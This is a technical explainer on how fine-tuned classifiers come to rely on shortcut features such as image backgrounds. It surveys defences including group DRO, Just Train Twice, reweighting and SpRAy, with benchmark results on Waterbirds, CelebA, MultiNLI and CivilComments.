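# Defending fine-tuned models against shortcut features: reweighting, group DRO and feature filtering, and their limits

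## How a fine-tuned model comes to rely on a shortcut

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller one for a particular task. The network already has many useful features, and the task data only has to redirect them. But the smaller dataset may contain a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. A model that relies on it can fail on data where that correlation doesn't hold. Many papers use the term "spurious feature" instead, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that separate research communities use different terms for the same problem. They describe a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on markers in the X-ray images. Both the markers and the frequency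 of pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the markers helped predict the label. Ordinary testing tends to miss this problem, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and carry the same correlation.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, an image dataset with a deliberate shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a background of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can usually predict the label from the background alone.

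A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list their sizes in the training set of 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups, and in both the background predicts the wrong label.

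Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on these images in the ordinary way. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any single group, was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The test set places each kind of bird on both backgrounds equally often, so that even the rare combinations have enough images for a stable measurement. The reported average then weights each group by its share of the training set, so a 40% error rate on a rare group barely lowers it.

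### What the average loss leaves out

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Nothing in the formula mentions groups, but one can sort the same sum by group. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $n_g$ its size, the objective is $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,L_g$, and for Waterbirds that comes to

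$$0.730\,L_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.220\,L_{\text{waterbird, water}} + 0.038\,L_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,L_{\text{waterbird, land}}$$

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and every image in both minority groups wrong. A classifier that failed only on the 56 waterbirds on land would still score 98.8%. If all four groups start with the same average loss, halving the loss on those 56 images lowers the objective by as much as reducing the loss on landbirds on land by 0.8%.

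The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy still classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups. It was large enough to fit the training data perfectly, which is called interpolation, and its training loss fell to near zero in every group. A large network can fit 56 images by incidental details of each picture without learning what a waterbird looks like. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows the mechanism in synthetic data with one task feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many pure noise features. With enough noise features, a plain linear classifier sorted most of the data by the shortcut and used the noise to fit the remaining tenth. The noise does not help on new examples, so the classifier fails on the minority groups at test time.

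When a network can't fit every training example, its average accuracy can stay high while it misclassifies most of a small group, as the group counts suggest. Sagawa and colleagues repeated standard training with the penalty on large weights raised to 10,000 times the default. Training accuracy stayed at 97.6% on average but fell to 35.7% on the worst group, which corresponds to classifying 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly. Worst-group test accuracy dropped to 21.3%. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave only 6.7%. Under the same restrictions, group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, did far better.

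### Simplicity bias

The group counts explain why a model that relies on the background makes few training errors, but not why it learns to rely on the background when the bird is a better predictor. The bird predicts the label in essentially every image (Waterbirds does contain some labelling errors), while the background predicts it in 95%. The common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to settle on features that are easy to learn even when harder ones are available.

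*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what networks learn when either of two features identifies the class. Each image stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. A network that saw only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of the stacked images, then shuffled one half at a time across the test images to break its link to the label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, even on the networks' confidence scores, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. All four networks relied on the digits and, as far as their outputs could show, had learned nothing about cars and trucks.

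The digit may have been a better predictor than the photograph, so Shah and colleagues also tested a dataset in which the simple feature was the worse predictor. It allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features allowed 100%. Small networks trained on the complex features alone got every test example right. When the simple feature was present, they used only that and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. This setup is much closer to the situation in Waterbirds.

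*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports, however, that networks do use the photograph when the digit no longer predicts the label well enough, so they prioritise the digit rather than ignore the photograph altogether. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on the stacked images in repeated rounds, each of which blocked the strongest directions in the weights from earlier rounds. The networks began to use the photograph only in late rounds, when most of the digit information was inaccessible. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives weak directions relatively more of each update, did not produce this change on its own.

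Why should an easy feature win? Part of the answer is speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network with one part for the shortcut and another for the task feature, that the shortcut part learns faster early in training if the shortcut is frequent and strong enough. Holstege and colleagues add a geometric reason that applies to a network's final linear classifier. The usual penalty on large weights amounts to

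$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $v_k$ measures how heavily the classifier relies on direction $k$ of the feature space and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along it. If backgrounds vary a hundred times as much as beaks do, the same reliance on beaks costs a hundred times as much. Rescaling the features so that all directions have equal variance raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, which is decent evidence that the effect is real. The same treatment made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text dataset whose shortcut is negation words, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that negation may not be a "simple" feature in this sense. I.e. simplicity bias explains the image benchmarks better than it explains every shortcut.

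The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A predictor costs a fixed number of bits $L$ to describe, plus $D$ extra bits for every label it predicts imperfectly, so its total over $N$ examples is $L + N D$. The shortcut has the smaller $L$ and the task feature the smaller $D$, and the task feature wins once

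$$N > \frac{L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{task}}}$$

They tested this on coloured digits, with colour as the shortcut, and on a variant with a more complex cue. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which networks actually switched features. The variant showed that more data can hurt, because a large enough dataset makes it worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are just as unreliable.

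In Waterbirds, knowing the background leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty per label, or some 1,170 bits over the whole training set. A network trained from scratch would therefore favor the bird over the background only if encoding the difference between waterbirds and landbirds took under 150 bytes more than encoding the difference between lakes and forests. That is far too little. This suggests that pretraining matters so much because a network that already represents beaks and feet has most of what it needs to tell the birds apart. Marty and colleagues propose this explanation without testing it.

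Results with newer models partly fit this account. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, fitted a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels, without changing the models. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.7% with the smallest model and 92.8% with the largest. A strong pretrained model can therefore nearly remove the problem on this dataset. It does not do so on every dataset, since the smallest model recognised only 31.1% of the blond men in CelebA, a dataset of faces. Pretraining also does not prevent a network from relying on the shortcut when no training example contradicts it. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a fine-tuned CLIP model, pretrained on images with captions, reached 73.9% worst-group accuracy on the usual Waterbirds and 18.7% on a version where every training bird matched its background. When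 both minority groups are empty, a classifier that uses the background can achieve the same average training loss as one that uses the bird.

### Three more datasets

CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the shortcut. In the training set, about a quarter of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are, so a model can do well on men without looking at their hair.

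MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers read the first sentence of each pair and wrote the second. In the training set, 76% of the pairs with *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the second sentence are contradictions.

CivilComments consists of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is a mention of an identity such as a gender, race or religion. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest, so this shortcut is far weaker than the others.

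| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mention | – | – |

Sagawa and colleagues reported these test accuracies for standard training in 2019; they did not use CivilComments. CivilComments has two versions. The one in the table merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, and the other keeps them separate, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

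### Adapters, and where a defence can act

Fine-tuning need not change every weight. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), gives each chosen layer a new weight matrix

$$W' = W + BA$$

in which the original $W$, of size $d \times k$, stays fixed and training adjusts only $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$). The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions the update can use, and it sets the adapter's capacity. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The objective is still the average loss, so the arithmetic of the groups carries over, and even a small update has room for a shortcut that consists of a single token (a word or piece of a word).

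A defence can act at several points in this process. Discarding landbirds on land, or drawing waterbirds on land more often, changes the shares $n_g/n$ in the objective. One can also keep the data and replace the objective. Retraining the last layer keeps the network's features and changes only how the final linear classifier weighs them. A filter can try to remove information about the background from the representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes from each image, before the classifier uses them. With an adapter, the update $BA$ is separate from the frozen weights, so one can inspect or restrict it directly.

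Most of these defences require information about where the shortcut is. Four of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared need group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. In practice, such labels rarely exist.

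## Dividing the training data into groups, with and without labels

When the shortcut is known, each group is usually one combination of label and shortcut value, such as bird type and background in Waterbirds. Balancing only one of the two still leaves the background predictive of the label. If land and water backgrounds are made equally common in the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that looks only at the background is still 91.8% accurate, because landbirds make up 98.4% of the images on land and waterbirds 85.2% of those on water. If the two bird types are made equally common instead, its accuracy is 95.0%. Its accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, only when all four combinations have equal weight.

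Each additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. Groups can also overlap. In the version of CivilComments that keeps identities separate, a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to more than one of the 16 groups. Group DRO works with one group per example, so Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, ran it on four merged groups instead.

An image's group can also be unclear, as when a Waterbirds background shows both land and water. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) replaces the group label with a probability. A landbird whose background is 60% likely to be water counts as 0.6 of a landbird on water and 0.4 of a landbird on land, and the size of a group is the sum of these fractions. The probabilities come from a background classifier that needs group labels only on the validation set. Group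 DRO with these fractions reached 91.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, against 90.7% and 88.7% with a definite label on every training image. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so predicted groups replaced annotated ones with no visible loss of accuracy. With group labels on just 5% of the CelebA validation set (988 images), worst-group accuracy was still 89.4%.

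### Groups that help and groups that don't

People often choose groups by looking for a part of the population on which the model does badly, but rebalancing those groups may not help. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work traced the gap to chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease and which were not equally common in men and women.

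Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has a label, a shortcut, and a further attribute $S$ that plays the part of sex in the X-ray case:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Attribute $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | odd or even | black or white background | red or green digit |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
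| CelebA | blond or not | gender | smiling or not |
| Civil Comments | toxic or not | mention of gender | mention of religion |

The images and comments are mostly real, but the researchers set the proportions. The shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of training examples with one value of $S$ and 80% of those with the other, but in only half of the test examples. With standard training, the model learned the shortcut. On the X-rays, its accuracy was 89.8% on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, and 65.9% on the test set. In the validation data, the model also did clearly better on examples with one value of $S$ than on those with the other, so an engineer who looked for a disparity would have found $S$ and tried to balance it.

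The team then trained 306 models with up to 15 different groupings per method. Two of the four methods, group DRO and resampling, reweight the data. Resampling draws every group equally often. The other two methods change the model. Domain-independent learning gives each group its own final classifier on top of a shared network, and CFair trains the network to represent examples from different groups similarly.

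The reweighting methods beat standard training when the groups separated examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label from examples where it doesn't. Grouping by label and shortcut together does this, as does a two-way split into "agrees with the shortcut" and "contradicts it". The best groupings raised the AUC (the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) by more than 0.07. Grouping by $S$, by label, by shortcut alone or at random tended to do worse than standard training. The methods that change the model did best with groups based on the shortcut alone, since they need both labels in every group. Across all methods and datasets, grouping by $S$ lowered the AUC in 10 of 16 experiments, by up to 0.14.

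Balancing $S$ did not even help the worse-off half of $S$. These are averages over the four datasets and the two reweighting methods:

| Grouping used in training | Lowest accuracy on either value of $S$ | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and label | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Agrees or contradicts | 77.2% | 4.0 |
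| Label and shortcut | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Label, shortcut and $S$ | 79.2% | 2.0 |

The damage in the second to fourth rows is about a point, which is within the spread between runs. There is much stronger evidence that these groupings fail to help than that they hurt.

The explanation is arithmetic. Label, shortcut and $S$ have eight combinations, and the test set gives each a share of 1/8. If reweighting gives combination $c$ the share $p_c$ of the training data, its distance from the test set (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

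$$\sum_{c} \frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_c}$$

This distance is 0.527 for the raw training data. Weighting the four pairs of label and shortcut equally reduces it to 0.113, and weighting all eight combinations of label, shortcut and $S$ equally reduces it to zero. Balancing by $S$, the label or the shortcut alone, or by $S$ and the label together, leaves it at 0.527, because the groups in each case were already equally common. Across groupings, the correlation between this distance and test performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97.

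The design makes the contrast very clean because resampling by the wrong groups had nothing to correct. In a real hospital, balancing by sex would change the data somewhat but still leave drains and wires correlated with disease.

The same arithmetic applies to how finely the data is divided. Splitting every group in two at random does not change the distance, and it made no significant difference in the experiments. Using real subcategories in Civil Comments, such as mentions of men instead of mentions of any gender, made no significant difference either. If someone is unsure which attribute matters, dividing too finely is therefore safer than dividing too coarsely. Small groups limit how far this can go. In Waterbirds, for example, halving the smallest group leaves 28 images from which to estimate a loss.

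Group DRO and resampling began to perform worse when more than 10% of the label-and-shortcut annotations were wrong, but they still outperformed standard training when half were wrong. This result and the success of the two-way split suggest that, when group labels are unavailable, it may be enough to guess which examples contradict the shortcut, even with a fair number of mistakes.

### Using a model's mistakes as group labels

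A model that relies on the background will misclassify birds on the wrong background, so its errors are a natural guess at the minority groups. The method of Liu and colleagues, called Just Train Twice or JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early, after $T$ passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each of these examples $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
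4. Train a second model on the new set. Only this one goes into use.

The error set for Waterbirds held about 257 images, a figure calculated from the published statistics on how overrepresented each group was in that set. The table below uses $\lambda = 20$ as an example.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images after copying | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
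| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,574 | 73.0% | 36.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 1,476 | 3.8% | 15.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 987 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 3,641 | 22.0% | 37.6% |

On the new training set, a classifier that used only the background would be right 74.6% of the time instead of 95.0%.

More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label. The early model misses them because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. So JTT also rebalances the two classes, which improves its results. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every image in the error set for a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. The method apparently works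 because of the mixture of groups in the error set rather than the particular images.

JTT is sensitive to the length of the first training run, $T$. On Waterbirds, the second model did well when $T$ was between 40 and 60 passes, and worse when it was much smaller or larger. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, which empties the error set. Worst-group accuracy can also fall during training, which suggests that longer training does not simply repair the early mistakes. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ with a group-labelled validation set, and JTT lost its advantage without one.

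Updating the error set more often as the second model improved gave lower worst-group accuracy in the paper's tests. Accuracy was 77.1% when the set was recomputed every 10 passes and 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50. Once the minority groups have extra weight, the second model probably makes its errors on other examples, so each update shifts the extra weight to those examples.

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO with full training labels, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The share ranged from 95% on CivilComments (69.3% worst-group accuracy, against 69.9% for group DRO) to 48% on MultiNLI (72.6% against 77.7%).

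### Making the first model rely on the shortcut more

If the errors are to mark the minority groups, the first model should use the shortcut as much as possible. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, achieve this by hiding the right answer from it. They start from a frozen CLIP model, which places images and text in the same feature space, so the words "waterbird" and "landbird" each have a vector there. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix $Z$, the projection

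$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

deletes from an image's features whatever lies along them. A linear classifier that sees only the remainder has to tell the birds apart by other means, and in Waterbirds the best means left is the background. For linear regression the researchers derive how much the weight on the shortcut changes:

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^{\top} r_o}{r_s^{\top} r_s}$$

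Here $\gamma$ is the weight before the deletion and $\gamma'$ is the weight after it. The vector $r_s$ is the shortcut feature minus the part that the remaining features can explain, and $r_o$ is the contribution of the deleted features minus the part that the remaining features can explain. Waterbirds are mostly on water, so $r_s$ and $r_o$ tend to point the same way and the weight goes up.

The second step assigns each image an inferred group based on its label and whether the biased classifier got it right. A new linear classifier then learns to predict the group. During training, the loss adds $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. With the true group sizes, this term would be about −4.45 for waterbirds on land and −0.32 for landbirds on land, so the classifier has to raise its own score for the rare group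 by an extra 4.1 to compensate. The term is not added at test time, so the rare group keeps the higher score.

The last step adds up the weight vectors of all groups that share a label. The result is an ordinary linear classifier with one weight vector per class that doesn't require inferring groups at test time.

With a small CLIP model on Waterbirds, the errors found this way included 80.4% of the worst group, and that group made up 44.3% of the inferred minority. The figures for JTT were 78.6% and 24.1%. The final classifier's worst-group accuracy was 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, compared with 75.1% and 84.1% for group DRO with true labels on the same frozen features.

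Zhu and colleagues' method worked better with true groups than with guessed ones, reaching 86.8% on one dataset and 91.5% on the other, gains of 2.5 and 0.4 points. Its lead over group DRO must therefore come from the rest of the method, mainly the adjusted loss. The projection added 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 21.1 on CelebA. With a larger CLIP model, group DRO did better on Waterbirds, with 90.8% to the method's 87.2%.

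### Ranking examples instead of collecting errors

An error set can be empty, but a ranking always has a bottom half. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, average the feature vectors of each class to get a prototype $\mu$, and score every training example by its margin:

$$s(x, y) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other}})$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the example's feature vector, $y$ its label, and "other" the opposite class. A landbird on water resembles the average waterbird more than most landbirds do, so its margin is low. After five passes of standard training, ProME splits the data at the median margin and continues training with penalties, one of which grows with the difference in loss between the halves. Finally, it freezes several checkpoints, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the best.

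Among the Waterbirds test images that Wang and colleagues plotted, 68% of those with low margins were mismatched, meaning that the bird appeared against the other type's usual background, compared with 1% of those with high margins. The lower-margin half of the training set can't have such a high share of mismatched images, because only 5% of all training images are mismatched. Even a perfect split would leave nine out of ten images in that half with matching backgrounds. The reported balanced accuracy of 0.74 implies that the actual split came close to this limit, placing roughly 95% of the mismatched images in the lower half.

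ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The inferred groups probably contributed little to this. On Waterbirds, nearly all of the gain came from refitting the last layer with true group labels. Wang and colleagues compared four variants on that dataset, which scored between 69.0% and 81.2% before the refit and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. One variant dropped the penalties, so it made almost no use of the inferred groups, and it still scored 90.7% after the refit.

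The table compares the three methods with others that use group labels more heavily. Scores are comparable within a study but only loosely between studies.

| Study | Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standard training | to select the model | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| | JTT | to select the model | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| | Group DRO | on all training data | 91.4% | 88.9% |
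| Zhu and colleagues, small CLIP model | JTT | to select the model | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| | Project-Probe-Aggregate | to select the model | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| | Group DRO | on all training data | 75.1% | 84.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, large CLIP model | JTT | to select the model | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| | Project-Probe-Aggregate | to select the model | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| | Group DRO | on all training data | 90.8% | 88.3% |
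| Wang and colleagues | ProME | to refit the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| | Last-layer retraining alone | to refit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |

### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Group labels require someone to know the shortcut already. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is a way to search for an unknown one. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) begin with an attribution map for each image, a heatmap that shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. They compute it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, so the pixels' scores add up to the output. For example, if two inputs contributed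 4 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 3, they receive 2 and 1.

One heatmap gives little information about the model as a whole, and thousands are too many to inspect by hand, so SpRAy clusters them. It shrinks the maps to a common small size and builds a graph that links each map to the ones most similar to it. The eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix indicate how many clusters there are. If the graph fell into four separate pieces, four eigenvalues would be zero, so a jump after the fourth-smallest suggests four clusters. A person then looks at a few maps from each cluster and decides whether the model is using something legitimate.

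Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older, non-neural image classifier and found four ways in which it recognised horses. In one cluster it relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and in the other two on a source tag in the corner of the photograph, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the prediction to "horse". A fine-tuned neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edge of the image, which was usually plain sky blue. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

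To turn clusters into groups, one assigns the same shortcut value to every image in a suspicious cluster and combines that value with the image's label. Delzer and Bender give an example with handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps of the zeros form two clusters, one for zeros that the model recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes clusters easier for a person to spot by using the same eigenvectors to plot the images in two dimensions.

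Heatmaps mostly show which parts of an image influenced the model's output. They can help to identify a cue like a tag in the corner, but not to distinguish two cues that occupy the same pixels, like a texture and a colour cast. Attribution scores from deeper layers can help to separate such cues. Even so, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and very small minority groups.

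One can also cluster the features without considering what the model does with them. *SAGE* (2026) reports that clusters of CLIP features matched the shortcut with over 90% purity on Waterbirds and CelebA. Purity is a lenient measure here, since about 70% of the Waterbirds images have a land background and putting every image in one cluster would therefore score about 70%. Separating the backgrounds was harder on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with four kinds of background, perhaps because cats and dogs look so different that the images cluster partly by animal.

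Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, do without a name for the shortcut altogether. Take the waterbirds that a model correctly calls waterbirds and the landbirds that it wrongly calls waterbirds. Whatever the two sets have in common, and the model responds to, cannot be what defines a waterbird. The researchers look for it as a small set of $K$ directions in the model's feature space, the columns of a matrix $A$. The projection

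$$P_A = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

keeps only the part of an image's features that lies along those directions. They train $A$ so that the model's own classifier, given only this part, still answers "waterbird" for both sets. A second term keeps the projected features close to the originals. The result is what they call a prediction shortcut. They then retrain the last layer so that it classifies whole images well and does badly on the projected part alone.

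The search needs images on which the model still makes mistakes. Training images gave little improvement on Waterbirds because the model already fitted most of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore used half of the validation set and kept the images with the most confident predictions. They used no group labels and selected models by accuracy on the worst class. Worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on CelebA and 74.3% on MultiNLI.

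The Waterbirds figure is less impressive because the validation set, like the test set, pairs birds and backgrounds evenly. The data are therefore partly balanced before any method is applied, and last-layer retraining with only class labels reached 90.3% in the same comparison. On CelebA, where the validation set has no such balance, that retraining reached 72.2%, 11 points below ShortcutProbe. An ablation on chest X-rays also makes the Waterbirds figure less impressive, because randomly chosen directions improved worst-group accuracy too. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the extra penalty rather than from locating the shortcut.

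### When the mistakes are not the minority groups

JTT and Project-Probe-Aggregate assume that a biased model's mistakes fall mostly on the minority groups, and ProME makes the same assumption about low margins. Let $m$ be the fraction of the training data that contradicts the shortcut, and let the first model have an error rate of $e_{\text{min}}$ on that fraction and $e_{\text{maj}}$ on the rest. The share of the error set that contradicts the shortcut is

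$$\frac{m\,e_{\text{min}}}{m\,e_{\text{min}} + (1-m)\,e_{\text{maj}}}$$

With $m$ at 5%, as in Waterbirds, the first model's error rate must be 19 times as high on minority examples as on the others for the minority to make up half of the error set. In the reconstruction above, the model misclassified 49% of minority examples and 3.1% of the others, a ratio of 16, and the minority made up 46% of the error set.

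Wrong labels can easily undermine JTT. If 3% of the majority images were mislabeled, a good early model would disagree with most of those labels, adding well over a hundred images to the error set. Copying each one 20 times would then train the second model to give the wrong answer. A hard task can also fill the error set with examples from outside the worst group. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of JTT's error set, which is consistent with JTT's poor performance there.

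The assumption also fails if the first model never picked up the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that uses the mistakes CLIP makes before any training on Waterbirds as the inferred minority. These mistakes included 46.4% of the worst group, and examples from that group made up 15.6% of the inferred minority. Both figures are well below those for JTT. In Wang and colleagues' formal model, the average margin of examples that agree with the shortcut exceeds that of examples that contradict it by $2\beta\lVert v\rVert^2$, where $v$ is the direction in feature space that encodes the agreement and $\beta$ is how far the class prototypes differ along it. If training has not made the prototypes differ in this way, $\beta$ is zero and a low margin does not indicate that an example contradicts the shortcut. Strong pretrained models may be approaching this condition, since the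 largest DINOv2 model already classifies most minority images in Waterbirds correctly, and its remaining mistakes are more likely to be odd or mislabelled images.

Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can check the error set with little work by labeling the shortcut by hand in a hundred examples from that set and a hundred from the rest. In the Waterbirds reconstruction, the bird would not match the background in 46% of the first sample and about 3% of the second. If the two percentages are close, the error set does not help identify the groups. Someone without a particular shortcut in mind can look through the error set for wrong labels and run SpRAy on it to see whether the mistakes share a cause.

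A further control is to replace the error set with random examples, taking the same number from each class. If the second model does just as well on a small group-labelled sample, the error set helped only through its mix of classes. This is a real possibility for CivilComments, where JTT looked strongest. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels there, without trying to find groups, did about as well as group DRO.

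## Rebalancing and reweighting the training data

When the training examples have group labels, or reasonable guesses at them, the most direct defence is to change how much each group counts. Suppose there are $n$ examples in $G$ groups, with $n_g$ examples in group $g$.

Upweighting keeps all the data and multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for rarer groups. The usual choice is the inverse of the group's frequency:

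$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)), \qquad w_g = \frac{n}{n_g}$$

Sorted by group, this sum is simply $\sum_g L_g$, so the average loss of every group counts equally.

Upsampling changes how often training uses each example but keeps the loss function the same. Each draw picks a group at random and then a random example from that group, so the probability of drawing example $i$ is $1/(G\,n_{g_i})$, where $G$ is the number of groups and $n_{g_i}$ is the number of examples in that example's group.

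Subsetting takes $m = \min_g n_g$ random examples from every group before training starts, discards the others, and minimises the average loss over the remaining set $S'$:

$$\frac{1}{Gm}\sum_{i \in S'} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

For Waterbirds the three techniques give these numbers, where one pass means 4,795 draws:

| Group | Images | Upweighting: weight | Upsampling: uses of each image per pass | Subsetting: images kept |
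|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 26.1 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 85.6 | 21.4 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 56 |

One waterbird on land now counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and subsetting keeps only 224 images.

Upweighting and upsampling have the same objective in expectation, up to a constant factor, and *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) notes that people often treat them as interchangeable. It also warns that oversampling a rare outcome makes a model overestimate that outcome's risk, which matters if someone will use the predicted probabilities. All three techniques also work with classes instead of groups, which removes the need for group labels.

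Weighting all groups equally is not necessarily best. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) shows this for linear regression with two groups. Bias is lowest when the groups have the same shares as in the test data, and variance is lowest when they keep their shares from the training data. The best weights lie in between and reach the test shares only as the training set grows without limit. On Waterbirds, weighting the groups equally reduces the effective sample size, by the standard formula $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, to about 650 images.

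### Why weights lose their effect

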